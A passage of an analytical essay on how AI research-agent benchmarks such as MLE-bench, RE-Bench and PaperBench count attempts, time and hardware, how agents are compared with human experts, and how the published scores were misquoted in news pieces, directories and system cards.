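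Later agents make better use of long attempts. PiEvolve, an agent that held the MLE-bench record in early 2026, has two leaderboard entries with the same language models and hardware. Its medal rate rose from 52.0% (39 medals per seed) with 12 hours per competition to 61.3% (46 medals) with 24. Five of the seven extra medals came from medium-complexity competitions. The leaderboard doesn't include pass@2, so it doesn't show whether two separate 12-hour attempts would have done as well. It should be possible to work this out from the developers' public grading reports.

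The AIRA2 experiments are a closer test of the same choice, because Hambardzumyan and colleagues compared agents over the same number of hours. Workers that built on each other's programs did better than workers that always started from scratch. The from-scratch system had eight GPUs, so its 24-hour result used 192 GPU-hours per competition. A leaderboard would count that result as a single attempt (pass@1), although it used as many GPU-hours as o1-preview's pass@8.

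### How RE-Bench fills a time budget

In RE-Bench, the number of attempts depends on the time allowed. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) gives the fullest account. METR sets a total time for a task, fills it with shorter attempts and keeps the best score. Each DeepSeek-V3 attempt lasted 30 minutes, so METR used two attempts for a one-hour budget, four for two hours and eight for four hours. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka also describe RE-Bench as best-of-k under different time budgets. The introduction to Cognitive Revolution's *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, a podcast episode with METR's Neev Parikh, gives the same description and adds that the extra trials significantly improved the agents' standing against human experts.

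In this method, k is the time budget divided by the length of one attempt. An 8-hour budget allows 16 attempts of 30 minutes, four of 2 hours or one of 8 hours, and all three would appear as an "8-hour" score.

The choice can change the score substantially. On RE-Bench's scale, the starting code scores 0 and a reference solution that took an expert much longer than eight hours scores 1. Suppose an agent averages 0.20 in a 30-minute attempt, 0.36 in 2 hours and 0.45 in 8 hours, and that scores at each length are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.15. The table shows the expected best score.

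| Length of one attempt | Average single attempt | Best within 8 hours | Best within 32 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 0.20 | 0.46 (k = 16) | 0.55 (k = 64) |
| 2 hours | 0.36 | 0.51 (k = 4) | 0.62 (k = 16) |
| 8 hours | 0.45 | 0.45 (k = 1) | 0.60 (k = 4) |

In this invented case, a single 8-hour attempt gives the lowest score on an 8-hour budget, even though the agent's average score is highest at that length. On a 32-hour budget, the 30-minute attempts score lowest. Running more, shorter attempts gains more from luck, but each added attempt gains less. If scores varied less between attempts, long attempts would do better at both budgets.

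METR varied the length of attempts by model. It chose 30 minutes for DeepSeek-V3 after a little experimentation, presumably on RE-Bench's own tasks because it had no separate ones for tuning. OpenAI's o1 had two-hour attempts, so an 8-hour score is a best-of-16 for DeepSeek-V3 and a best-of-4 for o1. Claude models also ran in a different scaffold. Tailoring the settings to each model is reasonable if the aim is to find out what it can do in eight hours, but the different attempt lengths mean that k varies between lines on the same graph.

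DeepSeek-V3's 16-hour score comes from 32 attempts of at most half an hour each, so its score would rise with total time even if the agent could not use a second half-hour. METR found that DeepSeek-V3 with 16 hours did about as well as o1 with one hour. Since o1's attempts lasted two hours, its one-hour score was presumably taken halfway through, which would make this a comparison between the best of 32 attempts and a single unfinished one.

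METR ran DeepSeek-V3 five times on each task and most other agents at least four times. Five half-hour attempts would take less time than even a four-hour budget allows, so each of the five runs may be a full set of half-hour attempts, but METR does not explain what it counted as a run.

Picking the best attempt is less of a problem on RE-Bench than on MLE-bench. On most RE-Bench tasks the agent can run the scoring function while it works, so a user could pick the best attempt in the same way. METR dropped one of the seven tasks, an experiment on predicting how models improve with size, from its best-of-k results. Models often did well on it by picking lucky numbers. They would not have tried different numbers on their own, but with 16 attempts the scaffold in effect does this for them.

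A time limit also makes scores depend on how fast the model runs. METR ran DeepSeek-V3 through an outside provider, Fireworks, whose speed varied over time, and notes that its RE-Bench results are sensitive to this. At half the speed, a model produces roughly half as much text in a 30-minute attempt, so it could score lower on a slower service.

Other evaluations limit tokens as well as time, as METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) describes, and those limits can also differ between models. In a later comparison on its general tasks, METR allowed DeepSeek-R1 8 million tokens per run and most of the other DeepSeek and Qwen models 2 million. It expected only one of the models, Qwen2.5-72B, to benefit substantially from more. If that is right, the fourfold difference did little harm to the comparison.

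### Hours and hardware on the MLE-bench leaderboard

Chan and colleagues tested whether hardware changes a score by running GPT-4o in AIDE on three machines. It won medals in 8.7% ± 0.5 of attempts with one GPU (the standard set-up), 9.1% ± 1.0 with no GPU and 10.2% ± 2.0 with two. The researchers read several logs from the two-GPU machine and found no sign that the agent had tried to use the second GPU.

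So this agent did not need most of its 1,800 GPU-hours per seed, and its medals must have come largely from competitions that an ordinary processor can handle. The test is too small to rule out a gain of two or three points from a second GPU. It is also weak evidence about later agents, many of which run experiments in parallel or train larger networks.

OpenAI suggests running each attempt for 24 hours on a machine with one A10 GPU, but many entrants use a different set-up. Attempts last from 12 to 36 hours, and the hardware entrants describe ranges from one V100, a chip from 2017, to two H100s, each several times as fast. The table shows some of the entries. MLEvolve and MARS+ are research agents that, like PiEvolve, run mainly on Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

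| Entry | Hours per attempt | GPUs | GPU-hours per competition | Medal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE (o1-preview) | 24 | One A10 | 24 | 17.1% |
| Neo | 36 | One A100 | 36 | 34.2% |
| R&D-Agent (GPT-5) | 12 | One V100 | 12 | 35.1% |
| PiEvolve | 12 | One H100 | 12 | 52.0% |
| ML-Master 2.0 | 24 | Two RTX 4090s | 48 | 56.4% |
| PiEvolve | 24 | One H100 | 24 | 61.3% |
| MLEvolve | 12 | One H200 | 12 | 61.3% |
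| MARS+ | 24 | Two H100s | 48 | 62.7% |

MARS+ has the highest medal rate of these agents, but it used four times as many GPU-hours as MLEvolve to win a medal in one more competition. MLEvolve and PiEvolve both scored 61.3%, but PiEvolve took twice as long. R&D-Agent scored slightly higher than Neo in a third of the time and on an older chip. The difference may be due to Neo's language model, which its developers did not disclose.

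GPU-hours are a rough unit, because an H100 does more computation in an hour than a V100. They also leave out CPUs, which matter for tabular data, and entrants' machines had between 12 and 64 CPU cores. The leaderboard has a column for hours but none for hardware, so readers have to look up the machine in each team's paper or submission.

PiEvolve's two entries are a useful model for reporting because they differ only in running time. If other teams submitted results at both 12 and 24 hours on the same kind of machine, readers could compare agents given equal time and hardware and see which were still improving after 12 hours.

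### Baselines with ten minutes

When Jiang and colleagues compared AIDE with the automated tool H2O on tabular Kaggle competitions, they gave H2O a 600-second search per competition. The general-purpose agent AutoGPT had a maximum run time of 600, presumably also in seconds. A person using ChatGPT worked until they had a valid submission, with no instruction to improve it.

The AIDE paper does not give AIDE's time limit on these tasks, but it reports model fees that were mostly under $1.50 per competition and reached about $2.50. H2O had no model fees, so a comparison at equal cost would have allowed it more computing time. A comparison at equal time would have required publishing how long AIDE ran. H2O searched for ten minutes, so some of AIDE's 16-point lead may come from extra time, which a standard error cannot correct for.

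Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka summarise two 2026 studies that controlled the budget more carefully. In one, by Ferreira and colleagues, agents that edited training code under a fixed computing budget narrowed but did not close the gap with classical methods of tuning a model's settings. In the other, by Rodrigues and colleagues, a language model advised a classical search on tabular data. With equal budgets and several seeds, the advice did not measurably improve results on new data once the searches with and without it started from the same default settings. Neither study tested AIDE, so it could keep its lead in a fair test, but these results make the ten minutes a more serious concern.

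### The price of another attempt

PaperBench's rules don't limit time or computing power and only encourage researchers to report what they used. Starace and colleagues set their own 12-hour limit for practical reasons. A 12-hour attempt by o1 costs $400 in model fees, so one attempt at each of the 20 papers costs $8,000. The automatic judge adds about $66 per submission, or about $1,320, for a total of about $9,320.

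| Experiment on all 20 papers, with o1 | Attempts per paper | Model fees and grading |
|---|---|---|
| One seed | 1 | $9,320 |
| The usual three seeds | 3 | $27,960 |
| Best-of-3, estimated from twice as many attempts | 6 | $55,920 |
| Best-of-8, estimated from twice as many attempts | 16 | $149,120 |

These sums exclude the GPU and anything the agent itself spent. Each agent had an OpenAI account with $1,000 for experiments that needed it. These prices probably explain why the published agent scores stop at three attempts. A pass@8 curve like MLE-bench's would have cost more than five times as much.

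The cost of grading also limits k. Picking the best of k attempts by final score requires grading all k, while choosing one by other means requires grading only that attempt. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, grading costs about a sixth as much as an attempt. With o1 as the judge, it would cost $830 per paper, twice as much as the attempt, for almost no gain in accuracy (an F1 score of 0.84 against 0.83). Human grading takes tens of hours per paper.

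The cheaper variant, PaperBench Code-Dev, cuts the cost of grading to about $10 per paper. Starace and colleagues expect its attempts to need half the time, which would bring the cost of a seed to about $4,200. The same money would buy twice as many attempts, but at an easier task. For o1, the correlation between scores on the two versions was only 0.48, so extra Code-Dev attempts would mainly give a more precise estimate of performance on that easier task.

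Agents with the same time limit can use very different amounts of time, because some stop early. In the main PaperBench experiment, every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet frequently finished early. When Starace and colleagues removed the option to stop and prompted the agents to work step by step, o1's score rose from 13.2% to 24.4% with the same 12-hour limit. Claude's fell from 21.0% to 16.1%, perhaps because the new prompts suited OpenAI's models better. Part of o1's deficit in the main experiment came from stopping early.

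On cheaper tasks, researchers can afford enough attempts to measure how much each one adds. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka allowed five hours of processor time for each attempt at their flight-delay task, so a best-of-10 had 50 hours. The second and third attempts each added about 0.0040 to the median score, while the sixth to tenth each added only about 0.0004.

Money can also be spent on a better model instead of more attempts. Averaged over three agents, the best of three attempts with the small GLM-5.3 Flash had a median of 0.7473, and one attempt with the larger GLM-5.3 had a median of 0.7482. These results are nearly equal, so three attempts with the small model would be the better buy wherever the large model costs more than three times as much per attempt.

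Prices per attempt can differ far more than that between scaffolds. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimated that a run cost $0.08 through the agent pi and $1.86 through Claude Code, with the same model from the same provider. Most of the difference came from caching, in which a provider charges less for text it has recently processed, because much more of pi's input qualified for the discount. At these prices, a comparison with equal k would spend about 23 times as much on Claude Code as on pi.

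## Comparisons with human experts

Matching the number of attempts is hardest when comparing agents with human experts, because experts cost far more per hour and can attempt a task from scratch only once. MLAgentBench avoids the problem by comparing agents with a starter program. The other comparisons use different numbers of attempts for people and agents.

| Comparison | Attempts behind the human score | Attempts behind the agent's score | Side that the difference favours |
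|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench | Best of three people per paper, chosen after one week | Average of three | People |
| RE-Bench, up to 8 hours | Single attempts by about ten experts per task | Best of k (16 for DeepSeek-V3 at 8 hours) | Agents |
| RE-Bench, 16 hours | Best of two experts | Best of 32 for DeepSeek-V3 | Unclear, because total hours match but attempts do not |
| MLE-bench | A team's final result, after up to five scored submissions a day | Average of single attempts without scores | People, though agents had newer tools |
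| AIDE on 16 tabular competitions | A team's final result | One result per competition, from an unstated number of attempts | Unclear |

### The best of three people on PaperBench

For their human baseline, Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had a PhD in machine learning or were studying for one, and assigned them to the papers they felt most confident about. They worked part-time over four weeks and could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT. Eight of the 12 attempts ran on the same kind of graphics processor the agents used, and the other four ran on a faster one. The participants' hours came from timesheets and included the time experiments ran overnight.

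After one week, only the leading human attempt at each paper continued. One of these four attempts stopped at 24 hours, so the headline comparison covers three papers. People scored 41.4% after 48 hours, while o1 averaged 26.6%, apparently in its 36-hour attempts. The 14.8-point gap reflects both a difference in skill and the advantage of taking the best of three human attempts.

A like-for-like comparison could use the average score of all three people who attempted each paper, but two of them stopped after the first week and Starace and colleagues do not give their scores. It could instead use o1's best of three 36-hour attempts, but the study reports only averages for those.

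PaperBench publishes the score of every 12-hour attempt by o1 in the scaffold that stopped it from finishing early. Over all 20 papers, the average is 24.4% and the best-of-3 is 29.8%, a gain of 5.4 points. Adding the same gain to o1's score in the human comparison would cut the people's lead from about 15 points to about nine. On the three papers where o1 gained most from best-of-3, the average gain was 11.8 points. Even if these were the three papers that people attempted, o1 would reach only about 38%. People would therefore probably still lead, unless o1's scores vary much more across 36-hour attempts than across 12-hour ones.

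If people's scores on a paper follow a bell curve, the best of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. For the average person to do no better than o1, the standard deviation between people would have to be about 17 points, more than twice that of o1's 12-hour attempts. Three people per paper are too few to rule out a spread that wide. Choosing the leader after a week also makes 41.4% slightly lower than a true best-of-3 at 48 hours, because someone who was behind might have caught up.

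The people's lead was largest in writing code. In 48 hours, the best of three people met 72.4% of the requirements for correct code, by weight, 20.4% of those for running it and 8.9% of those for matching the paper's results. In its 36-hour attempts at all 20 papers, o1 met 42.4%, 7.4% and 1.4%. The people attempted only three of the papers, but these were probably not unusually easy, because o1's overall score was almost the same on those three (26.6%) as on all 20 (26.0%).

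### Experts on RE-Bench

METR collected 71 attempts at RE-Bench from 61 people with professional machine learning experience. It recruited them from graduate students, its staff's contacts and applicants for its research jobs. Each attempt lasted eight hours, and the experts could use language models. METR asked them to reach a good score within two hours and the best possible score by the end, and warns that pursuing both goals may have lowered their scores at both points. After eight hours they averaged 0.64 on RE-Bench's scale.

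METR had no human attempts longer than eight hours, so it used the better of two different experts' attempts as the 16-hour score and the best of four as the 32-hour score. Four people who each start from scratch may do worse than one person who works for four days, because none of them can build on the first day's work. They may also do better, because they bring four sets of ideas and only the best attempt counts. METR acknowledges that its method might not show what people could do with more time.

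Jiang and colleagues write in the AIDE paper that AIDE with o1-preview found a faster kernel than any of nine experts did "within 64 hours". That figure is probably the total time for several attempts. If each expert worked for eight hours, it would equal eight attempts of that length.

Across the seven tasks, Jiang and colleagues report that AIDE was ahead of the experts within six hours, but the experts later caught up. They attribute its early lead to faster experiments and its later trouble to its search method, which always builds on the best program so far and can get stuck. AIDE did badly on tasks with large codebases or improvements that took several steps. On the task of building an agent for Rust programming contests, it tended to repeat small patches instead of trying new strategies.

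METR found that DeepSeek-V3's best of 16 half-hour attempts matched an expert at the 24th percentile, meaning that about three quarters of the experts did better in one eight-hour attempt. A typical half-hour attempt by the model would have ranked lower still, since the experts were scored on single attempts.

PaperBench shows the same pattern over a longer period. o1 led in the first hours, but people overtook it after 24 hours. Starace and colleagues suggest that o1 writes a lot of code quickly but then fails to work out how to improve it, while people start slowly, perhaps because they are reading the paper.

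On RE-Bench, some of this pattern could come from how the human scores for long time budgets are built. Suppose experts average 0.64 in eight hours, an agent averages 0.30 in half an hour, and both have normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 0.20. The table shows the expected best score.

| Total hours | Experts | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.64 (k = 1) | 0.65 (k = 16) |
| 16 | 0.75 (k = 2) | 0.71 (k = 32) |
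| 32 | 0.85 (k = 4) | 0.77 (k = 64) |

In this example, the agent matches the humans at eight hours and is clearly behind at 32, although nobody learns anything after the first eight hours. This happens because doubling the budget helps the side with fewer attempts more. Going from one attempt to two raises the expected best score by 0.56 standard deviations, while going from 16 to 32 raises it by only 0.30. PaperBench is better evidence that people benefit more from extra time than agents do, because the same person kept working on each paper.

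These results describe models from 2024 and early 2025. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench*, a web page based on METR's published logs, reports pass-or-fail success rates for newer models. The rates are about 1% for o1-preview, 19% for o3, 38% for GPT-5, 62% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 97% for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.3-Codex is an exception among the recent models, at 25%.

In its DeepSeek-V3 evaluation, METR counted a score of 0.8 or more as a success, well above the experts' eight-hour average of 0.64. It planned to set a separate threshold for each task, so the later logs may use different ones. If they are similar, Claude Opus 4.6's 97% success rate means that it beats the experts' eight-hour average on nearly every attempt, so the choice of k hardly matters.

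Comparisons on RE-Bench also rest on very few tasks. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Why does METR score o3 as effective for such a long time* pointed out that METR's RE-Bench result for o3 covered only five tasks, and gave little weight to o3 doing worse there than other models.

### Medals against Kaggle teams

The human scores on MLE-bench are the final results of Kaggle teams, who often had weeks or months. At five submissions a day, a team in a three-month competition could see about 450 scores on the public leaderboard. The agents had 24 hours and saw no scores, so the comparison favours the human teams in both time and feedback.

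Chan and colleagues warn that older competitions may have become easier, because agents can use methods that the original entrants did not have. They therefore rated each competition's complexity for an engineer working today. They also checked that sample submissions and gold-medal submissions still scored in line with the human leaderboard on their new test sets.

A medal means that one attempt by the agent scored among the top human entrants. Only nine people have ever won medals in 75 different Kaggle competitions, so a medal rate of 100% would match what the most successful entrants achieved over years.

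Chan and colleagues also note that a Kaggle Grandmaster, the site's highest rank, needs five gold medals, while o1-preview averaged seven on MLE-bench. Seven is a fair single-attempt figure, since it is 9.4% of 75 competitions, averaged over 16 seeds, with a standard error of about 0.6 medals. They caution that some of the 75 competitions do not award medals on Kaggle, that the datasets and grading differ slightly from the originals, and that the agent often had more recent technology than the human competitors.

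The comparison also doesn't adjust for how many competitions each side entered. Five gold medals count the same whether they came from ten competitions or a hundred. At a gold rate of 9.4%, o1-preview would need about 53 competitions to win five. GPT-4o won gold in 5.0% of attempts, equivalent to fewer than four medals in 75 competitions, but it would reach five in 100 similar ones. A person needs weeks for each serious entry, so an agent's medal count reflects how many competitions it can enter more than its skill in any one of them.

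The mix of medals supports the caveat that newer methods may have made old competitions easier. o1-preview won gold in 9.4% of attempts, silver in 4.1% and bronze in 3.4%, so more than half of its medals were gold. In a competition with 2,000 teams, only 14 of the 200 medals are gold, and a good entrant who sometimes wins a medal would mostly win bronze. When o1-preview won a medal, it often beat nearly the whole field, which is consistent with newer methods giving it an advantage. Leaked answers and small competitions, where gold medals are less rare, may also have contributed. Entrants in a live competition would have the same new methods, so o1-preview would probably win fewer gold medals there.

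### Beating half of the entrants

AIDE's average of 51.38% across 16 tabular competitions comes from real Kaggle rankings, which Jiang and colleagues obtained by submitting its predictions by hand in February 2024. They report one rank per competition and do not say how many attempts AIDE made or how they chose the result. Kaggle teams could also submit repeatedly, so either side could have had the advantage.

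AIDE beat the median entrant in eight of the 16 competitions. The paper's table of individual competitions appears to have its "above median" labels reversed, since it marks a result that beat 91.92% of entrants as below the median, but the total of 50% is correct. Over all 63 of Weco AI's competitions, AIDE beat 48.23% of entrants on average and beat the median entrant in 49.21% of competitions.

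The entrants are also a mixed group, because 11 of the 16 competitions come from Kaggle's Playground series, which is mainly for practice and open to anyone. Beating half of the entrants is much easier than matching an expert. The paper's other human baseline, a person directing ChatGPT, beat the median in only three of the 16 competitions. That comparison favours AIDE, because the person stopped at the first valid submission.

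Weco AI announced that AIDE beat more than half of human competitors. In response, Chan and colleagues estimate that the best models available then would beat the median human competitor on MLE-bench only about 10% of the time, and conclude that MLE-bench's competitions are harder than the ones Weco AI used.

How often an agent beats the median depends on which competitions are included. o1-preview in AIDE did so in 29.4% of attempts on all 75 competitions, but in 59.1% on the 22 low-complexity ones. Failed attempts also widen the gap. GPT-4o in AIDE beat the median in 14.4% of all attempts, but only 54.9% of its attempts produced a valid file, so it beat the median in about 26% of the valid ones. Weco AI's table has a rank for every competition, so it includes no failures. Counting only valid files would close some of the gap between 10% and 50%, and the choice of competitions probably explains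 most of the rest.

Later papers use AIDE's measure, now often called the Beat Ratio. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026) averages it over three attempts at each of five science tasks from MLE-bench. It reports a 6% improvement over AIDE for FOREAGENT, an agent that predicts which programs will work and so runs fewer of them. Stating the number of attempts makes the two agents easier to compare, but the human baseline is still a leaderboard of teams that had different amounts of time and feedback.

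### One expert against many attempts

The main argument for comparing one expert with many agent attempts is cost. Starace and colleagues value an expert's time at $100 an hour when they estimate the cost of human grading. At that rate, 48 hours of replication work costs $4,800, which would also pay the model fees for twelve 12-hour attempts by o1. The attempts can run in parallel and finish in half a day. A company that wants a paper replicated cares about the best result it can get for its money, which a single attempt would understate. The same applies to safety assessments of how much research a laboratory could automate. METR found in other work that simple methods using large amounts of model output can produce surprisingly strong results.

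This argument depends on being able to recognise the best attempt cheaply. On most RE-Bench tasks the scoring function does this. On PaperBench, the automatic judge would cost about $800 for twelve submissions, but it needs a rubric that took weeks to write, and a company replicating a new paper would not have one. If experts graded the submissions instead, at the 12 hours per submission that Starace and colleagues assume, grading would cost $14,400, three times as much as paying one expert to do the replication.

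Taking the best of many attempts can also hide a large difference in skill between agents and experts. In the RE-Bench example above, the agent's best of 16 attempts matches the average expert score of 0.64, but a single attempt reaches that score less than 5% of the time. Someone who could not score the attempts to find the best one would get 0.30 on average. METR accepted a version of this objection when it dropped the task on which models could win by picking lucky numbers, saying that its best-of-k method gave them an unfair advantage there.

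The best of four experts will usually beat a single expert, and a team that shares its findings may do better still, so a test of many agents against one person mixes differences in skill with the advantage of numbers. Giving both sides the same budget, including the cost of graphics processors, would be more informative. Agent attempts are cheap when model fees are the main cost, but on tasks that involve training large networks, every extra attempt needs its own hardware, and the price advantage over an expert shrinks.

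*ResearchGym* (2026) compares agents with the best published human results instead of recruiting experts. A published record is already the best of many researchers' attempts, usually an unknown number, so comparing it with an agent's average favours people. *ResearchGym* therefore reports both the average and the best of three attempts. On the task labelled CL, the average was 30.75 and the best was 80.4, so the other two attempts averaged about 6. The best attempts occasionally matched or passed the human record, but the averages on several tasks stayed well below the baseline.

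## How the published scores were quoted and misread

Most retellings of these results give the score without the number of attempts behind it. The resulting errors make agents look better than the experiments showed in some cases and worse in others.

### "16.9% of competitions"

Chan and colleagues define the medal rate as a share of attempts, and o1-preview in AIDE won about 203 medals in 1,200 attempts, or 16.9%. Their abstract, however, says that the agent earns at least a bronze medal "in 16.9% of competitions". Read literally, that means it can win medals in only about 13 of the 75 competitions. The medals came from at least 26 different competitions, because otherwise the agent's pass@8 could not have reached 34.1%. A typical round of 75 attempts produced about 13 medals, in a partly different set of competitions each time. The introduction adds the words "on average", which make the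 sentence accurate.

Chan and colleagues repeated the abstract's wording on OpenAI's web page about the benchmark, and the same phrase appears in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own AI engineering benchmark gives o1-preview top marks* and in *When Agents Train Algorithms*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The Decoder mentions that more attempts improved success rates but gives no figures. The DeepLearning.AI article doesn't mention repeated attempts, so its readers get a good estimate of what one attempt achieves but don't learn that eight attempts could win twice as many medals if someone could recognise the best one.

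The paper's reporting advice may have contributed to these misreadings. Chan and colleagues ask developers to state the model, scaffold, internet access, hardware, running time and any Kaggle solutions in the prompts. Their list omits the number of attempts, although the benchmark's repository calls for at least three.

### Retellings that overstate ability

According to The AI Report's *OpenAI's game-changing benchmark test*, GPT-4o's performance "doubled from 8.7% to 11.8%" when it had 100 hours instead of 24. That is a rise of about a third. The word "doubled" probably comes from a nearby sentence in the paper, where o1-preview's score "doubles" between one attempt and eight. GPT-4o's score did nearly double, to 17.0%, but with six separate attempts rather than more time.

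Steel.dev's directory page on MLE-bench gives the top model score as about 17% and credits it to AIDE with Claude 3.5. The score belongs to o1-preview, as Steel.dev explains further down the page. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's medal rate was 7.6%, less than half the figure in the heading.

In the AIDE paper, Jiang and colleagues reproduce the MLE-bench table correctly, labeling the figures pass@1 and giving the number of seeds. In the text, however, they write that AIDE with o1-preview won medals in nearly four times as many competitions as OpenHands, which ran on GPT-4o. With GPT-4o in both scaffolds, AIDE won medals in about twice as many, as they say in their introduction.

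They also cite the rise from pass@1 to pass@6 as a sign of AIDE's "persistent, Kaggle-style iteration". But pass@k combines independent attempts, so it rises for any agent that succeeds at a task only some of the time. Chan and colleagues published no pass@k curve for the other scaffolds, so their results don't show whether AIDE gains more from extra attempts than those scaffolds do.

For RE-Bench, Jiang and colleagues plot an "average score" for AIDE and for "top human scientists" without mentioning k. METR fills each time budget with attempts and keeps the best, so the graph most likely averages best results across the seven tasks. A reader would naturally take AIDE's lead "within six hours" to mean one six-hour attempt. If the result was instead the best of several shorter attempts, a single attempt would have done worse. "Top" is also stronger than METR's description of the humans as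 experts with professional machine learning experience.

Li and colleagues write in the FM-Agent paper that a 43.56% medal rate suggests their agent can outdo "the majority of human machine learning researchers" on certain complex tasks. Leaving aside the dispute over test scores, the figures support a narrower claim. Over three runs, the agent won medals in 98 of 225 attempts and beat the median Kaggle entrant in 116, just over half. Kaggle entrants include hobbyists and students as well as researchers, and many entered before the agent's tools existed.

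The same paper reports "top performance" in 33 of the 75 competitions, ahead of all other participants on the leaderboard. Those participants are probably other agents, because an entry that beat every human team would earn a gold medal, and the agent averaged only 17 golds per run. The paper also advertises a gain of 4.0 points over the previous best agent, but the error bars in its table imply a standard error of about 3.7 points for that gain.

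METR's time horizon, a newer measure that includes RE-Bench, is the length of task, judged by how long people need, at which a model has a 50% chance of success. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* introduces it as "the longest task that the model can complete", which sounds as if the model succeeds reliably. METR put o3's horizon at 92 minutes for a 50% success rate, but only 20 minutes for 80%.

### Retellings that understate ability

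Steel.dev's 17% also leaves out most of the progress since 2024. Its own text lists Disarray as the best agent, at 77.78%, but omits the warning about leaked test labels. Even entries that carry no such warning had passed 60% by early 2026.

Wizwand's *Machine learning engineering on MLE-bench (All)* lists AIDE's score as 17.12 without giving the language model, number of attempts, error bar or time limit. It dates all five entries January 2026, although OpenAI's leaderboard dates AIDE's to October 2024. A plot of scores against Wizwand's dates would put AIDE and Leeroo, which scored 50.67, in the same month and hide 14 months of progress.

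The directory Codesota reports that on RE-Bench, models from late 2024 "plateau after ~2 hours of autonomous work" while human experts keep improving. Under METR's method, a longer time budget often means more attempts rather than longer ones. For example, o1's eight-hour score in the DeepSeek-V3 evaluation came from four separate attempts. A flat curve after two hours would therefore show that extra attempts added little, but it wouldn't show how a model performs in the eighth hour of a single attempt. Codesota also omits METR's caveat that it expected "meaningfully higher agent performance" from a larger total budget across attempts.

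Codesota also gives o3 a RE-Bench score of 0.380, "normalized against human performance", without a time budget or k. Readers could take this to mean that o3 did 38% as well as a person. On METR's scale, however, human experts averaged only 0.64 in eight hours, so if Codesota's figure uses that scale, o3 scored about 60% as much as the average expert. Stanford AIMS Lab's success rate for o3, about 19%, counts only attempts that passed a threshold. Both figures can be correct, but they measure different things and can't be plotted as one series.

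### How safety reports count attempts

Companies also use these benchmarks to judge risk. With each major model, OpenAI publishes a system card describing the model's abilities and safety tests. OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, sets thresholds for categories that include AI self-improvement. METR publishes evaluations of models from several companies.

OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), published two months after the MLE-bench paper, reports that o1-preview earned at least a bronze medal in 37% of competitions when given ten attempts. The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (April 2025) includes PaperBench scores but no MLE-bench scores among its self-improvement tests. In the December 2025 card for GPT-5.2-Codex, OpenAI used smaller versions of both benchmarks. The table compares the settings.

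| Report | Benchmark | k | Who picks the best attempt | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1, December 2024 | MLE-bench, 75 competitions | 1 and 10 | The hidden test score, for k = 10 | 24 hours, up to 100 in some experiments |
| OpenAI, o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | PaperBench, 20 papers | 1 | Nobody | Not stated |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.2-Codex, December 2025 | MLE-bench, 30 competitions | "pass@1 or pass@n" | The hidden test score, if n is above 1 | 24 hours, up to 100 in some experiments |
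| OpenAI, GPT-5.2-Codex, December 2025 | PaperBench, 10 papers | 1 | Nobody | Not stated |
| METR, DeepSeek-V3, February 2025 | RE-Bench, 6 tasks | Two for each hour of budget; fewer for o1 | The task's own score | 30 minutes per attempt; two hours for o1 |
| METR, DeepSeek and Qwen models, June 2025 | RE-Bench and HCAST, 131 tasks | 1, from eight attempts per task | Nobody | 2 or 8 million tokens, depending on the model |

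"Pass@n" in the GPT-5.2-Codex card is hard to interpret because OpenAI does not give a value for n in its description of the test. The "n=30" in the section's heading is the number of competitions. OpenAI also does not specify there which experiments ran for 100 hours.

The label "pass@1" can mean different things. OpenAI's o3 card describes two ways of computing it on SWE-bench Verified, the software engineering benchmark. For models before o3-mini, OpenAI made five attempts at each problem and averaged only those that produced a valid patch. From o3-mini onwards, it averaged four attempts in a different scaffold. If a model made five attempts at a problem, produced two valid patches and solved it with one, the older method would give 50%, while counting all five would give 20%. OpenAI notes that failed attempts make little difference in the newer scaffold, but the older scores are still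 not comparable with the newer ones.

The US government's AI Safety Institute (US AISI, 2024) used MLAgentBench to test o1 before its release. It reported an average normalised score, whereas Huang and colleagues had reported a success rate.

### What a change of k does to a trend line

The published score for o1-preview was 16.9% in October 2024 and 37% in December. Most or all of the rise comes from counting ten attempts instead of one. The paper's curve had reached 34.1% at k = 8, so it would be at about 37% at k = 10. Readers who see the two scores without k could conclude that the agent's ability doubled in two months.

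Changing k in the other direction would hide progress. A newer model that won medals in 34% of single attempts would double o1-preview's single-attempt score, but a graph that mixed the two measures would show a drop from o1-preview's best-of-k score of 37%.

The choice of k can also reverse a ranking. OpenAI found that o1-preview and o1 did about equally well with few attempts, but with ten attempts o1-preview was 13 points ahead of the safety-trained version of o1. To see how this can happen, suppose one model always wins medals in the same 13 competitions, and another has an even chance of a medal in each of 26. Both win medals in about 17% of single attempts, but after ten attempts the second model reaches almost 35% while the first is still at 17%.

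It can even be unclear which model was tested. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, thezvi argued that OpenAI had largely tested something other than the released o1. The blogger asked OpenAI which results covered the full model and got no substantive reply within two days.

Changing the tasks can matter as much as changing k. OpenAI chose the 30 MLE-bench competitions from those under 50 gigabytes and "<10h". If the time limit refers to the benchmark's difficulty labels, this excludes all 15 high-complexity competitions. At its average medal rate for each label, o1-preview would score 8.8% on 30 medium-complexity competitions and 27.5% on a set of all 22 low-complexity competitions and eight medium ones. Comparisons between models within one OpenAI card avoid this problem if all the models attempted the same 30 competitions, but comparisons with scores from the full 75 do not.

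The o3 card reports PaperBench scores of 24% for o4-mini, 18% for o3 and 23% for o1. In the original study's main experiment, o1 scored 13.2%. The scaffold is the more likely reason for the ten-point difference, since o1 scored 24.4% in the original study when it could not stop early, but a reader could mistake the difference for an improvement in the model. A later card changed the reasoning setting from "high" to "Extra High" and used half as many papers. GPT-5.2-Codex set a record among OpenAI's models on this version, but comparing its score with those in the o3 card would mix the effects of the model, the reasoning setting and the number of papers.

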